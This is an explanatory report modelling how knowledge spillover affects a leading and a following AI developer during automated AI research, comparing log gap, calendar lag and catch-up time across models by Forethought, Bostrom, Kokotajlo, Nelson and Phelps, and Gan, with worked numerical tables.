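# Knowledge spillover between a leading and a following developer in models of automated AI research

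## The two-developer model and the ways to measure a lead

Knowledge spillover is progress that one organisation makes because another one discovered something. Economists call it diffusion when knowledge spreads between AI companies through ordinary channels, such as published papers, staff who change employers and products that competitors can study. It is usually called leakage when the owner tries to prevent it, as with the theft of code or a trained model. Spillover matters in models of automated AI research, meaning AI research done by AI systems, because in some of those models a small lead grows by itself. How far it grows depends on how much of the leader's knowledge reaches everyone else, and how soon.

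Such models usually simplify the field to two developers. The leader is the one with the more capable AI at a given moment, and the other is the follower.

### Why a lead might feed on itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how automating AI research could speed up software progress. AI improves when developers use more computing power or find better software, which here includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. For most of the field's history, people have done the software research. If AI systems can do all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers find still better software. This loop needs no new hardware. However, the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work.

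Forethought illustrates the two forces with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers take three months over the six, four researchers take four and a half months over the eighteen, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half and the next takes less again. Continuing that pattern, the calculated efficiency becomes infinite at month eight. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. The example leaves out two constraints that the same work discusses at length: experiments need chips, and training a new model can take months.

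With two developers in the accelerating case, the worry is that the leader will pull further ahead, because it has better AI researchers and so improves faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list among the consequences of an acceleration that small differences in technical skill between firms could become large differences in capability and power. RAND, a US research organisation, models rival blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and their stock of hardware and capital. It finds conditions under which feedback loops widen the gap until falling behind is "essentially permanent".

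Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, doubts that self-improvement secures a lead in this way. Suppose one company trains a model, that model trains its successor, and the successor trains a third. A fast follower could take the third model, use it to train a fourth, and gain the lead without paying for the earlier steps. Whitfill accepts the feedback loop for the sake of argument and disputes only that its benefits stay with whoever built it, so the disagreement is about spillover.

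The loop still looks too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research institute, computes from many benchmarks. On their calibration, progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, and the estimate would be lower if they had not taken at face value a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves. They call the calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

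### The own-research law

Own research is the progress a developer makes by itself, without knowledge from the other. To write it down, let A be the developer's capability level, a single number for how good its AI software is, and let g be the growth rate of A, the fraction by which it rises each month. Then

g = g0 × A^η

where g0 is the growth rate at A = 1 and η, the acceleration exponent, sets how strongly the growth rate responds to the level already reached.

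The law is a condensed version of a longer one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In the longer version, better software provides more AI labour for research, which speeds up progress. The speedup is less than proportional to the added labour because parallel researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments also need chips. The exponent η is the strength of this speedup effect minus the rate at which new improvements get harder to find.

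When η is above zero, each gain in capability raises its percentage growth rate. At zero, growth is exponential, at a constant percentage rate. Below zero, capability still rises, but its percentage growth rate falls. The fizzling example above has η of about −0.58 and the accelerating one about 0.42. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three regimes by the percentage change in the flow of discoveries that follows a 1% rise in the level. Their measure equals η plus one, so their threshold of one corresponds to η = 0.

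The law simplifies in two ways. It includes staff and chips in g0, so it describes a developer whose inputs stay constant until something is added. It also treats A as one number, although an AI can be very good at tuning algorithms and mediocre at much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and they consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. A represents narrow capabilities, so a large lead in A may not be an equally large lead in everything a government or a customer cares about.

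### Log gap, calendar lag and catch-up time

One developer's lead over another can refer to at least three different quantities, but people use "six months ahead" and "twice as good" as if they meant the same thing.

The log gap, written x, is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two developers' capability levels at the same moment. A log gap of zero means the developers are equally capable, and 0.69 means the leader's capability level is twice the follower's.

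The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. It is a backward-looking measure that anyone with dated test scores can estimate.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today. It depends on the follower's future progress, so it has to be forecast.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the same three ideas in a leader-follower model of a pause in AI development, but uses the plain difference in capability instead of the logarithm. In public commentary, scaling01 (2026) applied the distinction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Measured backwards, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the Epoch index. Measured forwards, the lag was 8.6 to 11 months, the time from the release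 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until trend lines for Chinese developers reached its estimated score.

The second range overstates the contrast somewhat. It is counted from April, when Mythos Preview came out, three months before Kimi K3 existed. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement, the same crossing dates are about 5 to 8 months away. A trend line also doesn't quite measure catch-up time, because it extends a period in which the leaders kept improving and the followers could keep learning from them. If a leader stopped improving, followers would eventually run out of new things to learn from it.

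The same lead can also be measured in both time and capability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. The four months are a calendar lag. The 8 points are similar to a log gap, because Cunningham and colleagues treat the index as the logarithm of capability, but they are measured in the index's own unit. If progress sped up, a four-month lag would correspond to more points.

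### Two developers who learn nothing from each other

Suppose no knowledge passes between the two developers. Both progress according to the same law with the same constant inputs, and the follower is today where the leader was L months ago.

The follower's growth depends only on its own capability level, and the growth law does not change over time, so the follower repeats the leader's path L months late and the calendar lag stays at L. The catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped, is also L, because the leader took L months to cover the same stretch.

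The log gap behaves differently. Its rate of change is the leader's growth rate minus the follower's:

dx/dt = g0 × (A_leader^η − A_follower^η)

The leader's A is the larger of the two. If η is above zero the bracket is positive and the log gap widens. At η = 0 both terms equal one and the gap stays constant. Below zero the larger A gives the smaller term, and the gap narrows. Solving the law, with time t in months and the leader at A = 1 when t = 0, gives the whole path:

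x(t) = (1/η) × ln[1 + η × g0 × L / (1 − η × g0 × t)]

For positive η, the denominator inside the bracket shrinks towards zero, so x grows without limit even though L never changes. At η = 0, the formula reduces to x = g0 × L.

At least in this simple case, a lead is self-reinforcing when measured by the log gap but not when measured by the calendar lag, because the follower accelerates too, half a year or a year after the leader. Which measure matters more depends on how the lead is used. If the leader can use its advantage at once, for instance to break into the follower's computers, the ratio of the two capabilities at that moment matters more. The catch-up time matters more for deciding how long the leader could pause without losing its lead.

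The result also depends on the two developers having equal inputs. A follower whose research runs at half the leader's speed at every capability level takes two months to make the progress the leader made in one, so its calendar lag keeps growing.

### The illustrative numbers

One set of numbers will serve from here on, as an illustration and not as a forecast. The base growth rate g0 is 0.10 a month. The acceleration exponent η is 0.5. The follower starts with a calendar lag of six months. Under the law the leader's capability is then

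A(t) = (1 − 0.05 t)^−2

which turns vertical at month 20. No real developer would reach infinite capability, of course. The vertical line marks the point where the formula stops describing anything and some limit that it omits must take over. The follower's curve turns vertical at month 26. At the start the capability ratio is 1.69 and the log gap 0.525.

The table gives the leader's and follower's capability levels for η = 0.5, then the ratio between them for η = 0.5 and two other values. All cases assume no spillover, the same g0 and the same six-month lag.

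| Month | Leader's A (η = 0.5) | Follower's A (η = 0.5) | Ratio, η = 0.5 | Ratio, η = 0 | Ratio, η = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 6.25 | 2.04 | 3.1 | 1.82 | 1.51 |
| 18 | 100 | 6.25 | 16 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

The starting ratios differ because a six-month lag is a larger capability gap where past growth was faster. By month 18, the same calendar lag corresponds to a sixteenfold advantage in one column and an advantage of about 40% in another.

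The assumed growth rate is close to recent experience. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is a growth rate of 0.09 a month. The assumed rate leaves out any jump in speed on the day automation arrives, which Forethought expects to be a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The assumed six-month lag is slightly longer than the measured lags above.

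The exponent, η = 0.5, is a steep assumption. Forethought's median parameters in the same work imply an η of about 0.05, and even its upper bounds imply only about 0.43. In the simpler set-up of its earlier paper, η = 0.5 requires software to double twice for every doubling of cumulative research effort, which is the top of the range of 0.5 to 2 that Forethought gives after allowing for fixed hardware. With η at 0.05 and everything else unchanged, the ratio would rise only from 1.81 to 1.91 over eighteen months, and the lead's self-reinforcing growth would be barely noticeable. The steep value makes the effect of each spillover assumption easy to see, but if the median estimates are nearer the truth, it exaggerates how fast an unaided lead would grow.

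### When compute grows

So far neither developer has gained any chips. Suppose instead that both developers' research capacity doubles every twelve months, the rate in Gan's calibration. The follower still has to make the same progress as the leader, but it does so later, with more capacity, and therefore faster. A calendar lag of six months shrinks to about 2.7 months after a year. This holds for any value of η, because η affects both developers identically at any given capability level.

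The log gap can widen even as the calendar lag shrinks. With g0 = 0.10 and η = 0.5, the calendar lag falls by more than half over that same year, but the capability ratio rises from 1.57 to 8.3 because the growth in compute also brings the vertical stretch of the leader's growth curve forward, to about month 13.

Here too, catch-up time differs from the calendar lag. At the start it is 4.4 months, against a lag of six months, because the follower would do all its catching up on newer hardware than the leader used. Catch-up time can fall even when neither side gains any capability. In Gan's example of a pause by both countries, compute growth alone cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Calling a lead "stable" therefore means little without specifying the measure and how the available chips are changing.

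All of this assumes that no knowledge passes between the two laboratories, so it is useful as a benchmark but describes real laboratories poorly. Epoch AI notes that researchers gossip and take jobs at laboratories with less compute, and that outsiders rebuild breakthroughs from public information, sometimes quickly, because knowing that something is possible helps them. Modellers have represented this spillover in several ways. Knowledge may reach the follower after a fixed number of months, at a speed proportional to the gap, or only as fast as the follower's own research enables it to absorb. The follower may also receive a leaked share of each discovery, or gain knowledge by stealing or getting access to the leader's models. In some models, spillover also changes the leader's own pace.

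## The follower as a fixed number of months behind

The simplest assumption about spillover is a delay. The follower's capability today equals the leader's capability τ months ago (τ is the Greek letter tau), and τ never changes:

A_follower(t) = A_leader(t − τ)

Scenario writers often treat the follower as a fixed number of months behind, perhaps because a lag in months is easy to understand. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind a fictional leader. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the scenario's account of the race with China, puts China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028. Gan also starts the follower six months behind, but research and diffusion change the lag from the first month.

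A fixed lag determines the log gap completely:

x(t) = τ × (the leader's average growth rate over the last τ months)

If the leader grows by 10% a month and τ is six months, the log gap is 0.6 and the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower. Once growth is ten times as fast, the same six months give a log gap of 6, and the leader is about 400 times as capable. The modeller fixes the lead in months in advance, but the lead in capability has no upper limit as long as the growth rate keeps rising.

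### Bostrom's comparison of lags and takeoffs

An early version of this reasoning appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. To answer this, Bostrom compares how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it (the takeoff) with the time lag between the front-runner and its nearest rival.

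If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the front-runner almost certainly finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way.

Bostrom judges which lags are plausible by looking at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important. The second country was 49 months behind the first on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellite launches, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

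Six cases are a small sample, and the lags vary widely, with three under five months and three at least three years. Some also depend on what counts as arrival. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, a year after the American one, which fits a 36-month lag only if a later test counts as the arrival. The lags also include the effect of whatever the second country learned from the first. Bostrom notes that the laggard often benefited from espionage and public information, and that a successful demonstration encourages others to try.

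Bostrom treats the lag between leader and follower as variable. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans needed more than a thousand to master porcelain. Public-key cryptography is a closer parallel to AI because it required no new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers knew its main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further, but he expects some lag to remain. Some projects will have better people or better luck, and a rival that backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the front-runner closely.

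The chapter's worked example shows why a follower may fall out of contention even if its takeoff overlaps with the front-runner's. In the example, a takeoff lasts a year and the front-runner starts six months before the follower. A project takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. When the front-runner finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months from the crossover. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and speeds down the other side.

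The example holds the follower's lag constant at six months, and it works only under that assumption. If the lag had fallen below three months by the end, the follower would already have passed the crossover. Bostrom gives reasons the lag could shrink or grow. Imitation helps laggards, but a leader with an AI workforce has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. He doesn't settle how these forces balance during a takeoff.

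### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that an ordinary lag could become decisive even in a gradual takeoff. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he restates and improves the argument, then withdraws its key step.

He begins with a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to dominate the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. In a faster takeoff, the lead a country needs should shrink proportionally, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are reasonably common today. A front-runner that keeps one for a few years while everything around it speeds up could therefore become dominant without lengthening it.

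Nobody managed this in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argues that this was because spies and copiers had an entire economy to steal from and decades to do it, whereas an AI company can keep its ideas inside one organisation and needs to do so for only a few years.

He says his mistake was to confuse a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He distinguishes the two with a toy model in which each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use, and may publish or hoard each discovery. If every project hoards everything, the front-runner's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. He compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart.

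The result changes if most ideas are public. Suppose the front-runner makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from a pool open to all. Its lead in ideas then grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply because the pool speeds up both developers equally. For example, a front-runner with 100 ideas that its rival lacks is a year ahead if the rival gains 100 ideas a year. If the rival gains 1,000 a year, mostly from the public pool, the same 100 ideas put the front-runner about five weeks ahead. It would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks to keep a one-year lead.

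This undoes the argument, because the lead needed for domination and the front-runner's actual lead now shrink together. A country with a tenth of the lead it needs before the acceleration still has about a tenth of what it needs afterwards. Kokotajlo still thought domination somewhat likelier than in past accelerations, because leaks and spying would probably speed up less than AI research, but he was unsure whether this would offset the shrinking lead. He also thought that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

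### The same path with and without spillover

Kokotajlo's identical cars exchange nothing, and yet their lag is fixed. The own-research law gives the same result, since two developers with equal inputs who learn nothing from each other stay L months apart. Set τ equal to L and the two descriptions produce the same curve on every date. Under a fixed lag the follower's growth rate is

g0 × A_follower^η

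which is exactly what its own research would deliver at that capability level, with nothing left for spillover to explain.

The same curve also fits a follower that does no research and copies everything the leader does τ months later, and one that researches at half the leader's speed and makes up the other half by copying. A constant gap in months between two lines on a chart therefore can't show whether knowledge passes between the developers.

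A follower that copies the leader and one that relies on its own research behave differently only when the leader's speed changes. Suppose the leader buys more chips and doubles its research speed today. The copier benefits from the extra speed six months later, so its lag stays at six months. The other follower gains nothing from the leader's chips, so after month six its lag grows by half a month every month, reaching 7.5 months by month nine. If the leader instead pauses, both followers catch up after six months. The copier then has nothing left to copy, while the other continues and takes the lead.

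China's lag in the AI Futures scenario depends on spillover, although this is not clear from the number of months alone. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. In the scenario, China puts 10% of the world's chips into a single project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. With half to two thirds of the leader's chips, the Chinese project should do research more slowly. If it ran at three quarters of the leader's speed and learned nothing from outside, it would fall another three months behind every year.

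China keeps up because, in the group's words, "algorithmic secrets are leaky". Competitors can learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the papers about it or hiring the people who built it, and in the scenario China also steals secrets and finished models. The forecast lag of 3 to 6 months therefore implies that a steady inflow of knowledge will roughly offset China's smaller supply of chips. The group expects this balance to depend on how strictly chip export controls are enforced. It thinks a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with weak enforcement, while a stronger lead could last until 2035 and beyond with strict enforcement.

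### Whether copying speeds up with research

The main objection to a constant τ is that copying is a kind of research. If AI makes research a hundred times faster, the time a rival needs to understand and rebuild a discovery may shrink too. The historical lags that Bostrom collected all come from a time when people did both the inventing and the copying.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, treats a fixed lag as the most serious objection to the idea that an early lead in AI becomes overwhelming. Davidson starts with countries that neither trade nor share technology and whose output follows the same accelerating curve from different starting sizes. The largest country grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of world output. Because they share the same curve, each smaller country reaches the larger one's earlier output levels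 after a constant delay, even without spillover.

He then reintroduces copying. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and he thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can train on the output of any model whose owner sells access to it. It also seems unrealistic to him to keep physical products such as robots or chips away from anyone who might take them apart. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and calls this the part of his argument he is least certain about.

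Kokotajlo disagreed in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote that even a small nation with a head start in automated AI research ("Years definitely, months maybe") could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He argued that leaks, spying and ordinary diffusion happen at human speed. If China ran its research at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and build their own version. A six-month lead would then correspond to 50 years of progress at the normal pace.

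Davidson replied that goods would also travel and spread through the economy 100 times faster. He saw no reason for copying a technology to speed up less than designing one from scratch, which was assumed to speed up a hundredfold, since the copier starts with extra clues such as the product itself. Kokotajlo then said they had misunderstood each other, because Davidson was picturing similarly capable AI on both sides while Kokotajlo was picturing AI on one side and people on the other. He accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce. But he did not think that was the relevant case, because for at least some months one country would be much further along than the rest.

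Davidson and Kokotajlo then disagreed about how good the follower's AI would be. Davidson pointed out that companies in Europe could buy American or Chinese AI and use it to copy new products. Kokotajlo answered that Chinese AI six months behind the frontier would be hopelessly uncompetitive during an explosion. On the numbers in *AI 2027*, when the leader's AI speeds up progress 100-fold, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Copying would then run at between 1 and 100 times normal speed, and a copy that took a month or two would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished. Davidson conceded that reverse engineering could well be too slow if progress were that fast. He still expected laggards to recover if the explosion fizzled out, or if several American companies competed to sell their best models abroad.

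By the end the two agreed that copying keeps pace with research if the copier has comparable AI. Whether a copier six months behind has comparable AI depends on how much slower its research is at that moment, and the example assumes a very steep path. Kokotajlo estimated the hundredfold difference by eye from the scenario and called the scenario itself an extremely unconfident best guess. The own-research law with η = 0.5, already a steep assumption, gives a much smaller difference. Eighteen months in, a follower with a fixed six-month lag does research at a quarter of the leader's speed. The difference reaches a hundredfold only in the last two days before the leader's curve turns vertical. If the leader's speed jumped on the day it automated its research, the difference would widen earlier, until the follower automated too.

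### A lag that shrinks as research speeds up

If copying keeps full pace with research, the lag is inversely proportional to the leader's growth rate. The log gap is the lag multiplied by average growth, so when one falls exactly as fast as the other rises, their product stays constant. The follower then grows at the same percentage rate as the leader, and the leader remains the same number of times more capable. With η = 0.5 and a six-month lag at the start, that number is 1.69. The lag falls in a straight line,

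τ(t) = 6 − 0.3 t

and reaches zero at month 20, when the leader's curve turns vertical. At month 18 research runs ten times faster than at the start and the follower is 0.6 months behind, or about 18 days.

Full proportionality is a strong assumption, because some steps in copying may take as long as before. People have to notice a discovery and obtain the product, chips have to cross borders, and new models have to finish training. Suppose such steps take up one of the original six months and the other five shrink in proportion. The table compares this case with the one in which the whole lag shrinks and the capability ratio stays at 1.69.

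| Month | Leader's research speed (start = 1) | Lag in months if all of it shrinks | Lag in months with a one-month floor | Capability ratio with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.89 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 5.1 |

For a year, the floor on the lag hardly matters. After that it dominates, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows without limit however short the floor is, because even one day is a large gap if capability doubles every few hours. But the floor's effect depends on how far research accelerates. If research speeds up tenfold and then stays at that speed, the leader ends up about 4.5 times as capable as the follower, compared with about 400 times if the lag stays at six months.

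A constant log gap also requires spillover, whereas a constant lag between equal developers does not. In this example the follower's AI does research at 77% of the leader's speed, so the follower's own work supplies 77% of the growth it needs to keep up, and spillover from the leader has to supply the other 23%. That contribution is 2.3% a month at the start and has to reach 23% a month by month 18. If it stayed at 2.3%, it would be negligible compared with the leader's growth, which is 100% a month by then.

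## Catch-up in proportion to the gap

With a fixed lag, the follower learns each discovery after the same delay, however far behind it is. In another group of models, the follower learns faster the further behind it is. The idea comes from the economics of education. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began by observing that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new techniques earlier. They thought educated farmers could better understand and judge information from farm journals, equipment companies and the Department of Agriculture. In their account, it is prudent for a farmer who gets less out of technical journals to wait until better-educated friends have used a technique successfully.

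Nelson and Phelps wrote two models of this. In one, the technology in use equals the best technology that existed some years earlier, and education shortens the delay. This is the fixed lag again, and they were not satisfied with it. They thought it unreasonable that the delay should be the same however profitable the unused techniques were, and somewhat unrealistic that more education should shorten it at once. In their other model, technology in use improves at a speed proportional to its distance from the best available:

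dA/dt = φ × (T − A)

Here T is the best available technology, A is the technology in use, and φ is the fraction of the gap that closes in each unit of time, which rises with education. If T grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at the same rate and stays a constant percentage behind. That percentage gap, (T − A)/A, equals the growth rate of T divided by φ, so it is larger when T grows faster and smaller when education is better. If T stops growing, the gap shrinks towards zero.

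The best available technology in this model grows by itself, and nobody who uses it discovers anything. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) adapted the idea to countries that also innovate. In their version a country's education affects both its ability to develop technology of its own and the speed at which it catches up with the leading country. For two AI developers, the same two terms give

growth rate of A_follower = g0 × A_follower^η + δ × x

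The term with η is the own-research law. The other term is spillover, which equals the log gap x multiplied by the diffusion rate δ, the fraction of the gap that spillover closes each month.

### A follower that only copies

Without the own-research term, the follower's log capability is a moving average of the leader's past log capability. The leader's level s months ago has a weight of δ × e^(−δs), so older levels count less. The weighted average age of these levels is 1/δ months. With δ = 0.10 that is 10 months, although half of the weight falls on the latest 6.9 months.

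It is as if every discovery had the same chance of reaching the follower in any given month, about 10% here, however old it is. Some arrive at once and others take two years, which is more realistic than a single delay for everything. But a discovery that has gone uncopied for two years is then as likely to reach the follower next month as one made yesterday. Nelson and Phelps suggested that a better model might let the speed of adoption depend on a technique's age as well as its profitability.

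If the leader grows at a constant rate, this copier stays 1/δ months behind and looks the same as a follower with a fixed lag. If the leader accelerates, the lag is shorter than 1/δ months, because the average of an upward-bending curve is higher than the curve's value at the average date.

Proportional catch-up differs most from a fixed lag when the leader stops. A follower that copies each advance six months later draws level six months after the leader stops. A follower that closes the remaining log gap at a rate of 10% per month never quite draws level unless it also does some research of its own. Without that research, 37% of the log gap is left after 10 months and 10% after 23 months.

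The measure of the gap also matters. Nelson and Phelps use the plain difference between the two levels, while the equation for two developers uses the difference between their logarithms. The two measures give nearly the same result for a small lead but very different results for a large one. Behind a leader that grows 10% a month, a pure copier with δ = 0.10 settles where the leader's capability is 2.7 times its own if the logarithmic gap sets its speed, and 2 times if the plain difference does. Behind a leader that grows 100% a month, the ratios are about 22,000 and 11. The plain difference gives a distant follower far more knowledge, because a tenth of a huge gap is many times the follower's own level. This report uses the logarithmic gap because the most detailed model of this kind for AI, described below, measures capability on a scale that behaves like a logarithm.

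### When a small lead grows

Now give both developers the same research ability. Spillover adds one term to the earlier equation for the log gap:

dx/dt = g0 × (A_leader^η − A_follower^η) − δ × x

When the lead is small, the difference between the two own-research rates is close to η × g × x, where g is the leader's current growth rate. A lead of 1% in capability makes the leader's research η% faster, in other words. The equation becomes

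dx/dt ≈ (η × g − δ) × x

so a small lead grows if η × g is larger than δ and shrinks if it is smaller. The size of the lead does not affect which of these happens. At η = 0 or below, any positive δ closes the gap.

In the running example, η is 0.5; let δ be 0.10. At the start, η × g is 0.05, half of δ, so the lead shrinks. By the formula, the lead should start widening when the leader's growth rate passes δ/η = 0.2 a month, which happens at month 10. The lead actually keeps shrinking until almost month 11, because the formula is exact only for tiny leads, and a lead of this size needs growth of about 0.22 a month to start widening.

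| Month | Leader's growth per month | Follower's growth from own research | Follower's growth from spillover | Capability ratio | Calendar lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 14% | 11.7% | 4.0% | 1.49 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 25% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 100% | 71% | 6.8% | 1.98 | 0.8 |

At the start, the follower's capability grows 12.9% a month from its own research and spillover combined, while the leader's grows 10%. By month 18 the leader is growing ten times as fast as it was at the start, but spillover has hardly increased, because it depends on the size of the gap and not on the speed of research. The capability ratio is then about 2, compared with 16 for two developers who learn nothing from each other. Even so, spillover does not remove the instability, and the ratio rises without limit in the last weeks before month 20. The calendar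 lag falls throughout, so the follower appears to be steadily catching up if the gap is measured only in months.

Under the own-research law, η × g equals one divided by the number of months left before the leader's curve turns vertical. A small lead therefore starts to grow when fewer than 1/δ months remain, where 1/δ is the average time a discovery takes to reach the follower. Growth starts 10 months before the curve turns vertical with δ = 0.10, five months before with δ = 0.20 and two and a half months before with δ = 0.40. Faster diffusion shortens the period in which the lead grows and makes the lead smaller when that period begins.

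Whether real developers would reach this point depends mainly on η. With Forethought's median η of about 0.05, the leader would have to grow 200% a month for a small lead to compound faster than a δ of 0.10 erodes it. The median eightfold jump on the day of automation would raise growth only from 10% to 80% a month. With η = 0.5, the same jump would make η × g 0.4 on the first day, four times δ.

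All this assumes that δ stays constant while research accelerates. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying speeds up with research, which in this model means whether δ rises. If δ always equals the leader's growth rate g, the lead grows only when η > 1, whatever the speed, and the lead in the example would shrink all the way to the end. If the slow steps in copying take as long as before, δ stays near its old value and the leader's growth reaches the threshold. δ could also fall, because rivals can't poach an AI workforce.

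### Gan's follower

The calculations so far assume both developers have equal research ability. Gan gives the follower a much weaker research effort and lets diffusion make up most of the difference. The model covers the takeoff from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. An index F measures capability, from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and about 15 of those months to reach 0.5.

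The follower's progress is

dF_follower/dt = a0 × e^(γt) × 10^F_follower + δ × (F_leader − F_follower)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts from a base speed a0, grows with the follower's research capacity at the rate γ (a doubling every 12 months), and becomes ten times faster as the index goes from 0 to 1. The rest is diffusion, which is zero if the follower is ahead of the leader. The leader's own research has the same form with a higher base speed.

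The gap in this equation is the difference in the index, but equal steps on the index multiply research speed by equal factors, as equal steps in log capability do under the own-research law. The earlier threshold therefore still applies. If the two countries had equal compute and δ were the same, a small lead would start to grow about 12 months into the 18-month takeoff.

Gan sets the two unknowns, a0 and δ, so that the follower is six months behind, moves at the speed the leader had six months earlier, and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. This gives a diffusion rate of 10.6% a month and an own-research speed about 13% of the leader's at the same capability and date. The follower starts at −0.058 on the index and advances by about 0.0076 a month, of which 0.0062 (81%) comes from diffusion and 0.0014 from its own work.

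If both countries race at full speed, the gap on the index in the solved equations grows more than tenfold, from 0.06 to over 0.6, by the day the leader finishes. The calendar lag falls from six months to about five over the same period. On that day the follower is only about a third of the way through the takeoff.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time look inconsistent at first. To explain the difference, Gan uses a simpler version in which the follower's own research has a constant speed a. When the leader halts with a gap of G, the follower closes the gap at a speed of a + δ × G. Own research closes a fixed amount each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains. The gap reaches zero after

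catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was G/(a + δ × G) months behind, and catching up takes longer than this by a factor of (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. The factor is 1 with no diffusion and rises without limit as u grows. It reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, where diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt.

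The extra six months come from the follower slowing down as it catches up. Suppose it is six steps behind and moves one step a month, 0.8 by diffusion and 0.2 by its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it each month, so the first three steps take 3.8 months and the last three take 8.2. By the end, the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

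In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as the follower gains chips and better AI. If that research stayed at its starting speed, the formula would give about 16 months. The speedup reduces this to 12 months, the target that Gan imposed.

A leader need not stop completely, and the same equation covers one that merely slows down. If it moves at a steady speed ν, the gap tends towards a rest point, a size at which the forces that widen and close it balance:

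rest point = (ν − a) / δ

If ν is at least as large as a, the rest point is not negative and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower overtakes in finite time, unless the leader reaches its goal first. Overtaking depends only on each developer's own research, because diffusion disappears as the two draw level.

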